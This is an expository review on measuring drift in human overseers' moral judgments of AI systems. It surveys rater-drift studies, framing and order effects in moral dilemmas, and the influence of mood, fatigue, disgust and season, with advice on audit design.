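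Suppose a board has teams of raters re-score 100 old essays on a six-point scale. A team passes if at least 65 essays get the same score as before and the average stays within 0.1 points of the old one. One team gives 70 essays their old score, raises 16 by a point and lowers 14 by a point. Its average rises by 0.02 points, so it passes. A second team also gives 70 essays their old score, but it raises 3 by a point and lowers 27 by a point. Its average falls by 0.24 points, so it fails. Only the second team has drifted, although both teams matched the old scores equally often.

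The board sets the limit beforehand because supervisors who have seen the results and know what rescoring would cost can usually find a reason to accept them.

Markers can drift by becoming more severe or more lenient, which changes the average score, or by avoiding the ends of the scale, which can leave the average unchanged. To detect this narrowing, the board has to check whether the new scores as a whole are less spread out than the old ones. Looking only at the top and bottom essays can mislead, because an essay that received the top score last year probably had some luck with its marker. It will tend to score lower this year even if the markers have not changed, and the lowest-scoring essays will tend to score higher.

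Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, followed 16 markers who scored writing by 8,285 primary school pupils over seven marking days, then scored the first day's work again. For 10 of the 16, severity at the end differed significantly from severity on the first day. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, studied a national writing test for 14-year-olds in England and found that markers tended to bunch their scores towards the middle. They found no significant drift in the severity of the markers as a group, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the group's average to assess one overseer.

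Large drift seems to be rare on easy tasks with known answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) draws on data from 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 simple images, with an average accuracy of 95%. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for only 18 of them.

### Hidden repeats outside examinations

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) proposes a similar check for annotators, who would label a small fixed set of texts again at the start of each new batch. It also suggests pausing the project for a discussion or a rest if the average run of identical labels is longer than about 1.8. It recommends checking every batch because agreement over a whole project can look high even when the last batches have become much worse.

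A small set of repeated examples may not reveal drift in a rater's standard. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, had two annotators label examples of the habit, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Each annotator unknowingly labelled 80 examples twice. The first gave the same label both times to 61 examples, and the second to 67. Although the second annotator was more consistent, only their standard appeared to shift. They labelled 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day.

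The repeated examples barely showed this rise. Two of the second annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it, which could easily happen by chance. The rise was visible only in the full batches, and the researchers could interpret it only because the examples came in random order. Otherwise, the second batch might have contained more annoying writing. An auditor who can randomise the work that overseers receive could also compare full batches, which would provide far more data than hidden repeats.

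### What carries over to overseers

An auditor can use much of the exam boards' method. The auditor can mix old cases into an overseer's normal queue without announcing them, and set the limit for acceptable change before seeing any results. By checking both the average and the number of identical answers, the auditor can distinguish a shift in one direction from inconsistency.

Recognising a text may interfere with retesting less than expected, because raters can forget the score they gave. Gailit and colleagues interviewed their two annotators after the second round. Both recognised some of the texts after four months, including a news story about a house fire, but neither remembered their earlier scores. Memorable cases could still be a problem over shorter delays, and a moral verdict is probably easier to remember than a position on a 100-point scale.

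The benchmark is less suited to overseers. An exam board treats the agreed score of an old essay as correct, so a marker who departs from it has made a mistake and needs retraining. An overseer's earlier judgment is only a record of what they thought at the time. A company that retrained overseers to match their old answers would treat even well-reasoned changes of mind as errors.

Exam markers also have a rubric, as did the reviewers who scored AI-led job interviews. An overseer deciding whether an AI system was right to reveal a user's secret may have only a general instruction about privacy. Raters seem to be less consistent when a category is loosely defined. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified 20 persuasion techniques in written dialogues and then labeled some of the dialogues again. They kept 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face",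 making an outrageous request so that the next one seems modest, but only 41% for "liking", a much vaguer category.

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports an extreme example. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment a function, such as "disruption" or "negotiation", then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Shvets measured consistency with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them was not the cause. The study covers only one person and unusual texts, but if someone can apply their own scheme this differently from one reading to the next, changed answers under a vague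 moral rule are weak evidence that an overseer's values have changed.

### When raters change because they improve

Raters also get better with practice, so a team that has learned something will change some of its answers when it grades the same work again.

Markiewicz and colleagues designed their study to test whether annotators would label the same dialogues the same way twice. The annotators, who included psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. They kept about 65% of their technique labels. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators used "labelling", which means telling someone what kind of person they are, 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often. The most common substitution was from "liking" to "labelling".

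This is systematic variation, and an auditor who compared only the two rounds might well report it as drift. Markiewicz and colleagues think it is mostly learning, as people replaced a broad, intuitive label with a more precise one. The annotators also became more certain of their answers and faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6. Experts agreed with one another slightly more in the second round, while agreement among the non-experts did not improve.

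Speed and certainty are weak evidence of improvement, since people can become quicker and surer while getting worse. The evidence from AI models seems stronger. They predicted the main set's labels better when given second-round labels as examples, with the overlap between predicted and actual labels rising from 0.521 to 0.536 with 30 examples. But the same annotators had labelled the main set after a group session that clarified the instructions, and the first round took place before that session. The second-round labels might match the main set better because they share its conventions, whether or not those are more accurate.

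Growing agreement between raters can be misleading in the same way. When two of the Estonian annotators rescored 250 texts, their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. Gailit and colleagues had chosen 220 of those texts because the original scores were far apart. Extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt even if the raters learn nothing, so the higher correlation may not mean that the two had converged on a better understanding of the task. Across the full set of 1,000 texts, their original scores already had a correlation of 0.63.

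Comparing raters' labels with a trusted answer key gives much better evidence. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators labelled AI responses, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and labelled the same responses again. The researchers measured each annotator's improvement by comparing both rounds with labels set by three experts. A gain means that the annotator moved closer to a standard the annotators did not set, though remembering particular answers from the workshop could also produce a gain.

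Many moral judgments have no such answer key, so an auditor has to design the study to separate learning from value drift. The auditor can let overseers practise on similar cases before the first measurement, so that their fastest learning is already over. The auditor can also compare them with people who get the same training and grade the same amount of work but haven't had the exposure to AI that is causing concern. If both groups change in the same direction by the same amount, practice is the more likely explanation.

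## How wording and question order change moral judgments

Overseers may also change their answers because the auditor asked the question differently. People can judge the same act with the same consequences differently if the wording changes, a different case comes first, or the answer format changes. These effects tend to shift most people's answers in the same direction, so an auditor can easily mistake them for value drift.

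### When two questions are about the same case

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording that makes no moral difference to the case. The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reproduces it in full. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader chooses between two programmes to fight it. In one version, the first programme means that "200 people will be saved", and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, the first programme means that "400 people will die", and the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

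Both versions offer the same two programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. But 72% of people who read about lives saved favoured the first programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

If the disease threatened 900 people instead of 600, a different answer would not be a framing effect, because the case itself would have changed. McDonald and colleagues excluded experiments of this kind, such as one that put 15 workers on the trolley track instead of 5. It is sometimes less clear whether the case has changed. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, lists a trolley experiment in which 65% of people thought it permissible to kill one person to save five when the text said "you" would do it, and 90% thought so when it said "John" would. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, though some philosophers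 count it as one, because readers know a lot about their own motives and abilities and nothing about John's. An auditor should therefore not treat "Would you have approved this?" and "Should the reviewer have approved this?" as the same question.

An order effect is a change in judgment caused by which case a person judged first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked academics about variants of the trolley problem with a runaway boxcar. In random order, each participant judged Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, and either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar’s path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither.

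| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, people thought diverting the boxcar in Switch was slightly good if they judged it first and slightly bad if they had just judged one of the other cases. Ratings of Push changed much less. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between Switch and Push. Only 24% gave the two the same rating when Switch came first, but 45% did when Push came first.

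One explanation is that thinking about one case draws attention to part of the causal structure of another. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* take this explanation from work by the psychologists Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann. Someone who has just thought about using a person's body to stop a boxcar may pay more attention to the person on the sidetrack. If so, the first case may have helped them notice something that matters morally, and the changed judgment would not simply be a mistake. The change would still be a problem for an auditor looking for value drift, because the overseer's values would be the same whichever case came first.

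An order effect can also build up over a series of small steps. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments* (Faiciuc, 2025), 179 people judged a version of the footbridge dilemma repeatedly as the number of lives saved went up and then down. Most answered consistently, but 24.6% either switched at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their switching point depended on whether the number was rising or falling. For example, someone might start approving of the push when it would save 50 people and keep approving until the number fell to 10. Between those numbers, that person's judgment depends on what they were asked before. The 24.6% also includes people who switched at a fixed threshold, which is not an order effect because they were responding to the number of lives saved.

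### How large wording effects are

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments (49,564 participants) that described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. Where the experiments gave the two descriptions to different people, the groups differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. If a case divides people about evenly, this is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% approving.

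The true average is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Small experiments with small effects were largely missing from the literature, and many results sat almost exactly on the usual threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues estimated the missing results and added 93 of them, the average fell to 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly 55% against 45%. This kind of correction is rough, but it suggests that the published average is about twice the true one.

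An auditor can't just subtract either average from their own results, because the effect varied widely between experiments. About 85% of the experimental results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, such as one with a different catastrophe, so there is much less evidence about cases that resemble an overseer's work. The 25 results from cases in which no lives were at stake averaged 0.43, not significantly below the 0.51 for life-and-death cases, so wording probably matters for less dramatic judgments too. The auditor would have to try both wordings of a particular question to find out how much the wording matters for it.

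### Philosophers are no less susceptible

Training and experience with similar cases might help overseers resist these effects. Professional philosophers are a demanding test of this idea because many of them have taught the trolley problem or published on it.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. Order even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers who had judged the side-effect cases first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had judged them last.

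The 2015 study tested whether expertise would reduce order and framing effects when people were prompted to reflect. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. The researchers made half of each group wait at least 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the order and framing effects were no smaller.

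When a disaster problem was worded in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32% when it was worded in terms of people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who reported expertise on these specific problems, or a stable opinion about them before the study, did no better than the rest. Specialists in ethics seemed to do worse on the boxcar cases, but there were only 99 of them and the difference from other philosophers was not statistically significant. Among these specialists, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

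The finding about general principles is less certain. In 2015, the order of the boxcar cases made almost no difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% versus 62%). But their view of a different principle, about harming someone face to face, depended on whether they had judged Push or Drop. It is too early to conclude that order has no effect on judgments of principles, or that it affects them as much as it affects judgments of cases.

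According to *Framing Effects*, Wiegmann and Joachim Horvath found in 2020 that expert ethicists were susceptible to framing in the disease problem but seemed less susceptible than lay people to four other biases. Training may help with some effects, but an auditor has no good reason to assume that experienced overseers are free of them.

### What a comparison between groups hides

Most of these experiments show each person only one version of a case, then compare the two groups that saw different versions. The difference between the groups estimates net change, which is the share of people whose judgment would reverse in one direction minus the share whose judgment would reverse in the other. It can be much smaller than the total share of people who would change their answer.

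Suppose that 100 philosophers would choose as those in the 2015 study did, with 79 taking the risky programme when the text describes deaths and 32 when it describes people saved. The 47-point difference doesn't show how many of them would change their choice between versions. If all 32 are among the 79, then 47 people would change. But if only 11 would take the risk in both versions, 89 would change, because 68 would take it only when they read about deaths and 21 only when they read about people saved.

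Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need to show the same people both framings. They did this for four types of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Such studies are still rare. Only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues tested the same people under both wordings.

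Testing the same people on both wordings creates a different problem, because some of them would have changed their answers even if the wording had stayed the same. In *Fallible but improvable*, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of pairs. Much of that could be ordinary variation, since people who judged identical sacrificial dilemmas a week apart changed 49% of their ratings. The two figures come from different scales and cases, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the effect of wording. Researchers can separate that effect from ordinary variation by giving another group the same wording twice.

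The people in *Fallible but improvable* then judged the cases again. Inconsistency within the pairs fell by 23% on average among those who again saw the cases one at a time, and by 38% among those who saw both cases in a pair on one screen. Nobody had tried to influence these people, yet their answers changed systematically just because they had a second chance. A similar change in overseers' answers between an auditor's first and second rounds would not be evidence that exposure to AI had caused it.

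### Changing how people answer

People may also judge the same two acts differently when the task changes. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies, with 719 participants in total, comparing two kinds of sacrifice. In one, someone directly kills one person to save many. In the other, someone kills one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, and saves only a few.

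People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated both together. A likely reason is that people struggle to tell whether a number of lives is large or small without a comparison, whereas direct killing seems bad on its own. The reversal appeared both when the researchers compared different people and when they tested the same people both ways.

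Landy and colleagues also compared three tasks: rating the acts, choosing between them, and matching, in which people typically fill in the number that would make two options equally good. Matching draws attention to numbers, and people favoured the direct killing that saved many lives more often in that task than when choosing or rating. People who said they trusted their intuition tended to be the most susceptible to these reversals.

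Smaller changes to the wording or number of answer options may also affect moral judgments. *It's not right but it's permitted* points out that researchers use "right", "permissible" and "appropriate" interchangeably when they ask about an act, although experiments have given conflicting results on whether people treat the words as synonyms. *Framing Effects* describes a study in which philosophers were more willing to endorse killing one person to save nine when the question offered five alternatives than when it offered six.

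A company could easily make changes like these without thinking of them as changes to the audit. It might replace a ten-point rating with an approve button, or redesign the screen so that overseers see two AI responses side by side. If overseers then seemed to care more about the number of people affected and less about how the system had acted, the new screen alone could explain the difference.

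### Whether framing makes moral intuitions unreliable

Philosophers disagree about what these results say about moral judgment in general. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who has co-written several of the studies above, uses them against moral intuitionism. Moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments are justified even if the person can't infer them from anything else they believe. They call such judgments moral intuitions. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

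1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that premise 3 is true.
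5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

The reasoning behind premise 2 is that an act can't be both wrong and not wrong. If someone condemns the act under one wording but would have accepted it under another, at least one of those judgments must be mistaken, even if nobody knows which.

Demaree-Cotton accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument but thinks premise 2 is too strong, because eyesight sometimes misleads people and they are still justified in believing most of what they see. She therefore revises it to say that intuitions are unreliable if framing is *sufficiently likely* to determine them. For the argument to remain valid, premise 3 must then say that framing is sufficiently likely to determine intuitions in many circumstances.

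Demaree-Cotton estimates that likelihood from differences between groups. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. 88% of people judged lying to a friend to be worse when they had read about him lying to a stranger first, compared with 66% when they read about the friend first. From this 22-point difference, she concludes that 78% of people would have given the same judgment in either order. Across the statistically significant effects she reviewed, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, with a range from 60% to 96%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if the chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton argues that most of these judgments are reliable enough by that standard.

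These numbers are relevant to the revised premise 3, and they probably understate how many people change their judgments. The 22 points are a net change, so with the same percentages, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could have judged differently in the other order. McDonald and colleagues similarly object that a difference between groups does not give the chance that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. Demaree-Cotton also left out the original disease problem, where the difference was 50 points, because it asks which programme people favour rather than which is morally right. McDonald and colleagues include it.

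Other evidence supports Demaree-Cotton's view. If journals publish mainly large effects, typical effects are smaller than those in her table. She also excluded experiments that found no effect from her average. She expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions on which people hold strong views. Her expectation is consistent with the finding that people rarely reverse their judgments of clear cases when the wording stays the same.

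However, several influences may act at once outside the laboratory. If three independent framing effects each had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is above Sinnott-Armstrong's limit. Demaree-Cotton discusses this objection and says nobody had studied how such effects combine.

Better estimates wouldn't settle the revised premise 2, because it depends on how much error is too much, which is not an empirical question. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the stakes, so an error rate that is tolerable in an imaginary case could be unacceptable when a mistake would do serious harm. In an earlier paper, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues replied to the philosopher Joshua May, who had argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments,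 and only slightly. They thought his estimates were wrong, but also that framing would be a problem for moral judgment even if the estimates were right.

Both sides assume that the two versions of a case are equivalent, which some philosophers dispute. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that people may have good reasons for some of their reversals. In the disease problem, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. It would then make sense to prefer the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with their data. If people were responding only to what the words meant, each wording should have had the same effect whether it came first or second, but people's second answers moved towards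 what the first wording favoured. This suggests that interpretation is at most part of the explanation.

Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion about moral intuitions in general seems stronger than this evidence can support. But a judgment can be reliable enough to be justified and still be too sensitive to wording to use in an audit. If a new wording leaves 80% of judgments unchanged but shifts the other 20% in one direction, the group's average changes a lot. Ordinary reversals change it much less because they go in both directions.

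### Fixed and randomized question forms

Suppose an auditor asks 100 overseers in January whether it is acceptable to release an AI system whose safety filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and 60 say yes. In July the question is reworded to say that the filter lets 10% of harmful requests through, and 45 say yes. The overseers appear to have become stricter, but the new wording alone could have caused the change. Asking 10,000 overseers would reduce sampling error, but it would not separate the effect of the wording from a real change in values.

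The simplest remedy is to use the same form in both audits, with the same wording, order, response scale and screen layout. The form may still make overseers more lenient or more severe than another form would, but by about the same amount each time, so the effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one result from the other. The auditor can then measure change, but shouldn't treat the 60% as the overseers' true level of approval.

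The main drawback of reusing the same cases is that overseers who recognise a case may repeat their old answer, which would hide real drift and make the normal variation in their judgments look smaller than it is. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names to reduce this risk, but kept the names' gender, ethnicity and length the same. Names that differed in these ways could introduce a framing effect of their own.

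A fixed form also can't control what overseers judge before the audit. Someone who has spent the morning reviewing dangerous requests may judge the first audit case differently from someone who has been reviewing recipes. Opening every audit with the same few practice cases might reduce this effect, though no study here tested that.

The other remedy is to randomly assign the wording or order each overseer gets on each occasion. Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when judged first and 4.2 when judged second. Without randomization, if an auditor put Switch first for everyone in January and second for everyone in July, the average would rise by one point with no change in anyone's values.

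Now suppose that the order is random for each overseer in each month and affects everyone equally. About a quarter of overseers judge Switch first in January and second in July, so their ratings rise by a point. Another quarter do the reverse, so their ratings fall by a point, and the remaining half see no change. The average change is zero, so order no longer biases the average, but it adds a standard deviation of about 0.7 points to individual changes. This adds only about 0.07 points of uncertainty to the average across 100 overseers, but a single overseer's rating could rise or fall by a whole point because of order alone.

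Randomizing every time therefore suits an audit of a large group better than an audit of one person. A compromise is to randomize the order once for each overseer and reuse it in later audits, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did with their dilemmas. Each person's order effect then largely cancels out when the auditor compares their two sets of answers, and the group's result doesn't depend on a single arbitrary order.

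The auditor can do the same with wording by always telling half of the overseers that the filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and the other half that it lets 10% through. If overseers really have become stricter, approval should fall in both halves. If it falls in only one, the auditor should suspect that the change comes from how people read that description.

Sometimes a company has to change a question, perhaps because the old one describes a product that no longer exists. Before retiring the old version, it can randomly assign people in the same audit to one version or the other and measure the difference in their answers. An auditor who learns about the new wording only afterwards can't tell how much of the change in answers it caused.

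## How mood, fatigue and season change moral judgments

Even if an auditor keeps the wording and order of the questions the same, an overseer may be rested and cheerful in the first round and tired or anxious in the second. Psychologists have tested many such influences, and several famous effects shrank or vanished when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Nobody has found one that comes close to explaining how often people reverse their moral judgments, but a few could still shift a whole group's answers enough to look like value drift.

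### Occasion noise and stable differences

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), use the term occasion noise for variation in one person's judgments of the same case that comes from the state or circumstances of the moment. They separate it from two kinds of stable difference between people. One overseer may be stricter than a colleague about everything, which they call level noise. Another may be lenient in general but strict about privacy, which they call stable pattern noise. If the three are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

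total variance = level variance + stable pattern variance + occasion variance

Stable differences between overseers make them disagree with each other, but these differences cancel out when an auditor compares one overseer's answers with that person's earlier ones. The remaining variation is occasion noise and any real change.

People who are more easily disgusted tend to judge moral offences more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23 between the two tendencies. But someone who is easily disgusted this week will probably be easily disgusted next week too, so this trait can't explain why their moral judgments change. Disgust could explain those changes only if passing feelings of it altered the judgments.

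### Disgust and cleanliness

In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall and her colleagues published experiments in which participants judged moral cases near a foul-smelling spray, in a filthy room, or after recalling a disgusting event or watching a disgusting film clip. Disgust seemed to make their judgments more severe, but only among people who were highly conscious of their own bodily sensations, according to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*. In two further experiments, with only 40 and 44 participants, people judged more leniently after unscrambling sentences about cleanliness or washing their hands.

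*Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports preregistered replications of both cleanliness experiments, using Schnall's own materials and samples large enough to give at least a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. Neither effect appeared.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to the case being judged. On average, the disgust made judgments 0.11 standard deviations harsher. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' preference for striking results, the estimate fell to −0.01. They treat even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have inflated it.

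Disgust's effect on moral judgment seemed strongest for tastes and smells. In one experiment with 57 participants, those who drank a bitter herbal mixture judged moral offences 1.09 standard deviations more harshly than those who drank water. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, pooled 11 repetitions of the experiment with 1,137 participants, who rated six acts, such as shoplifting and eating one's dead dog, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong). Participants rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for how disgusting it was, compared with 1.4 for water. But their average wrongness ratings were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. Since the people who drank fruit punch were the harshest, it is hard to attribute even the small gap between the bitter drink and water to disgust.

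A more recent review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It found that momentary disgust made moral judgments harsher by 0.30 standard deviations across 61 studies, and by 0.41 in the 17 that used tastes, smells and other sensations. Its headline figure of 0.40 also includes studies of how easily people are disgusted in general. Salvo and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but they included only peer-reviewed publications, and the results varied enormously between studies. They also included the original bitter-drink experiment but not its 11 repetitions. For taste, at least, Ghelfi and colleagues have the better evidence, because each laboratory registered its plans in advance and its results counted whether or not they were striking. The two sides agree about cleanliness. Salvo and colleagues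 found that cleansing had an average effect of 0.00 across 21 studies.

Most of these experiments compared different people. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same 36 students judge the same six cases three times, two weeks apart, which is much closer to how an audit would work. Each time, the students sat next to an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or water. They condemned harm to people and animals more strongly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one. The smells made no difference to their judgments of impure acts, such as drinking urine, where some theories predict that disgust matters most. With so few participants and several possible comparisons, these results could easily be due to chance.

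### Amusement and music

The best-known experiment on good moods is Valdesolo and DeSteno's *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006). They showed 79 people five minutes of either a television comedy or a documentary about a Spanish village, then asked whether it was appropriate to push the man in the footbridge dilemma. Ten of the 41 people who watched the comedy approved (24%), compared with 3 of the 38 who watched the documentary (8%). The comedy had no such effect on whether people would divert the trolley with a switch. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that amusement had offset the bad feeling people get from imagining the push.

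The evidence for this is weak. If just one of those ten people had disapproved, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test.

Pastötter, Gleixner and colleagues (2013) tested the explanation in *To push or not to push?*, using larger groups and two versions of the final question. In the first experiment, 400 people listened to cheerful Mozart or mournful Barber and read the footbridge story. Half were then asked whether it was appropriate "to be active and push the man", and half whether it was appropriate "to be passive and not push the man". Compared with people who had heard the mournful music, those who had heard the cheerful music were more likely to favour pushing when asked the active question, by 0.50 standard deviations, and less likely when asked the passive question, by 0.57. A second experiment with 360 people found the same pattern.

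Pastötter and colleagues think that a good mood makes people more inclined to accept whatever idea they are considering. If it only dulled the horror of pushing someone, it should have made people more willing to push whichever question they were asked. An auditor who always asks "Was this acceptable?" could therefore mistake a cheerful team for a permissive one.

These effects are suspiciously large. In the second experiment, cheerful music improved people's reported mood by only 0.26 standard deviations compared with neutral music, but shifted their moral judgments by about 0.4. One possible reason is that the dilemma made participants less cheerful before they reported their mood.

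A tendency to say yes may not fully explain the effect either. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research using a statistical model that separates concern for consequences, concern for moral rules and a general reluctance to act. It describes two studies of American students, in which those who heard happy music were less sensitive to moral rules than those who heard neutral music. In that model, a general readiness to say yes should mostly show up as less reluctance to act rather than as less sensitivity to moral rules. The safest conclusion is that mood can affect answers to sacrificial dilemmas, that the direction depends on the question, and that there is no settled explanation.

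### Sleep loss and tiredness

One influential theory holds that judging by consequences takes mental effort, so tired or distracted people should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies that tried to make people think more or less carefully, with 14,003 participants in total. Some studies gave participants a string of characters to memorise while they judged, some limited their time, and some wore them out beforehand. The average effect was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. Rehren left out four other studies for lack of data, none of which had found a significant effect.

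Only two of the studies deprived people of sleep, one with 26 participants and the other with 37. These samples are too small for an auditor to conclude that a sleepless night leaves moral judgment unchanged.

Such experiments test whether tiredness pushes people towards one kind of answer, but not whether it makes their answers erratic. Tiredness might make some people stricter and others more lenient, leaving the average unchanged. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, both tired and rested, and compare how often they contradict themselves in each state.

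Tired overseers may also stop reading carefully. The testers who blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a coding session had probably stopped paying attention, and an audit taken at the end of a long shift could have the same problem.

### Parole hearings before and after a meal

The most famous evidence that fatigue or hunger affects real decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after each break.

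This is evidence of occasion noise only if the early and late cases were equally strong, because the judges weren't ruling on the same case twice. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard argued in a published reply that they weren't equally strong. They interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order of cases wasn't random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer.

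On those figures, the order of the lawyers could explain at most a fall from 35% to 15%, much smaller than the fall from 65% to nearly zero. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. But when the order of cases is not random, other differences between early and late cases could also contribute to the decline.

The psychologist Andreas Glöckner pointed out in 2016 that favourable rulings took longer, about seven minutes compared with five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with short ones, which are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations suggested that the original analysis had overestimated the effect for this reason. Hunger or fatigue may still have influenced the rulings, but these records can't show by how much.

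An overseer's work records have the same weakness. If a company sends routine requests in the morning and disputed ones in the afternoon, a fall in approvals after lunch doesn't show whether tiredness affected the decisions. To measure the effect of tiredness, the company would have to assign comparable cases to random times of day.

### Moral values through the year

Unlike mood and fatigue, season affects everyone in a region at about the same time. Hohm, O’Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analysed 232,975 responses to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that people in the United States gave on a public website between 2011 and 2020. Respondents endorsed loyalty, authority and purity most strongly in spring and autumn and least strongly in summer and winter. Their endorsement of care and fairness showed no consistent seasonal cycle.

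Season had a small effect on individuals (a standardized coefficient of 0.08), accounting for less than 1% of the variation between individual responses. It accounted for about 14% of the variation in weekly averages, where most of the differences between people cancel out.

A seasonal cycle that explains less than 1% of the variation can still matter for a group. Hohm and colleagues modelled the cycle as a sine wave, whose standard deviation is about 0.71 times its height. A coefficient of 0.08 therefore implies a height of 0.08 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly 0.2 from peak to trough. If this applied to overseers, an auditor who questioned them in March and again in June would see their average concern for loyalty, authority and purity fall by about 0.2 standard deviations.

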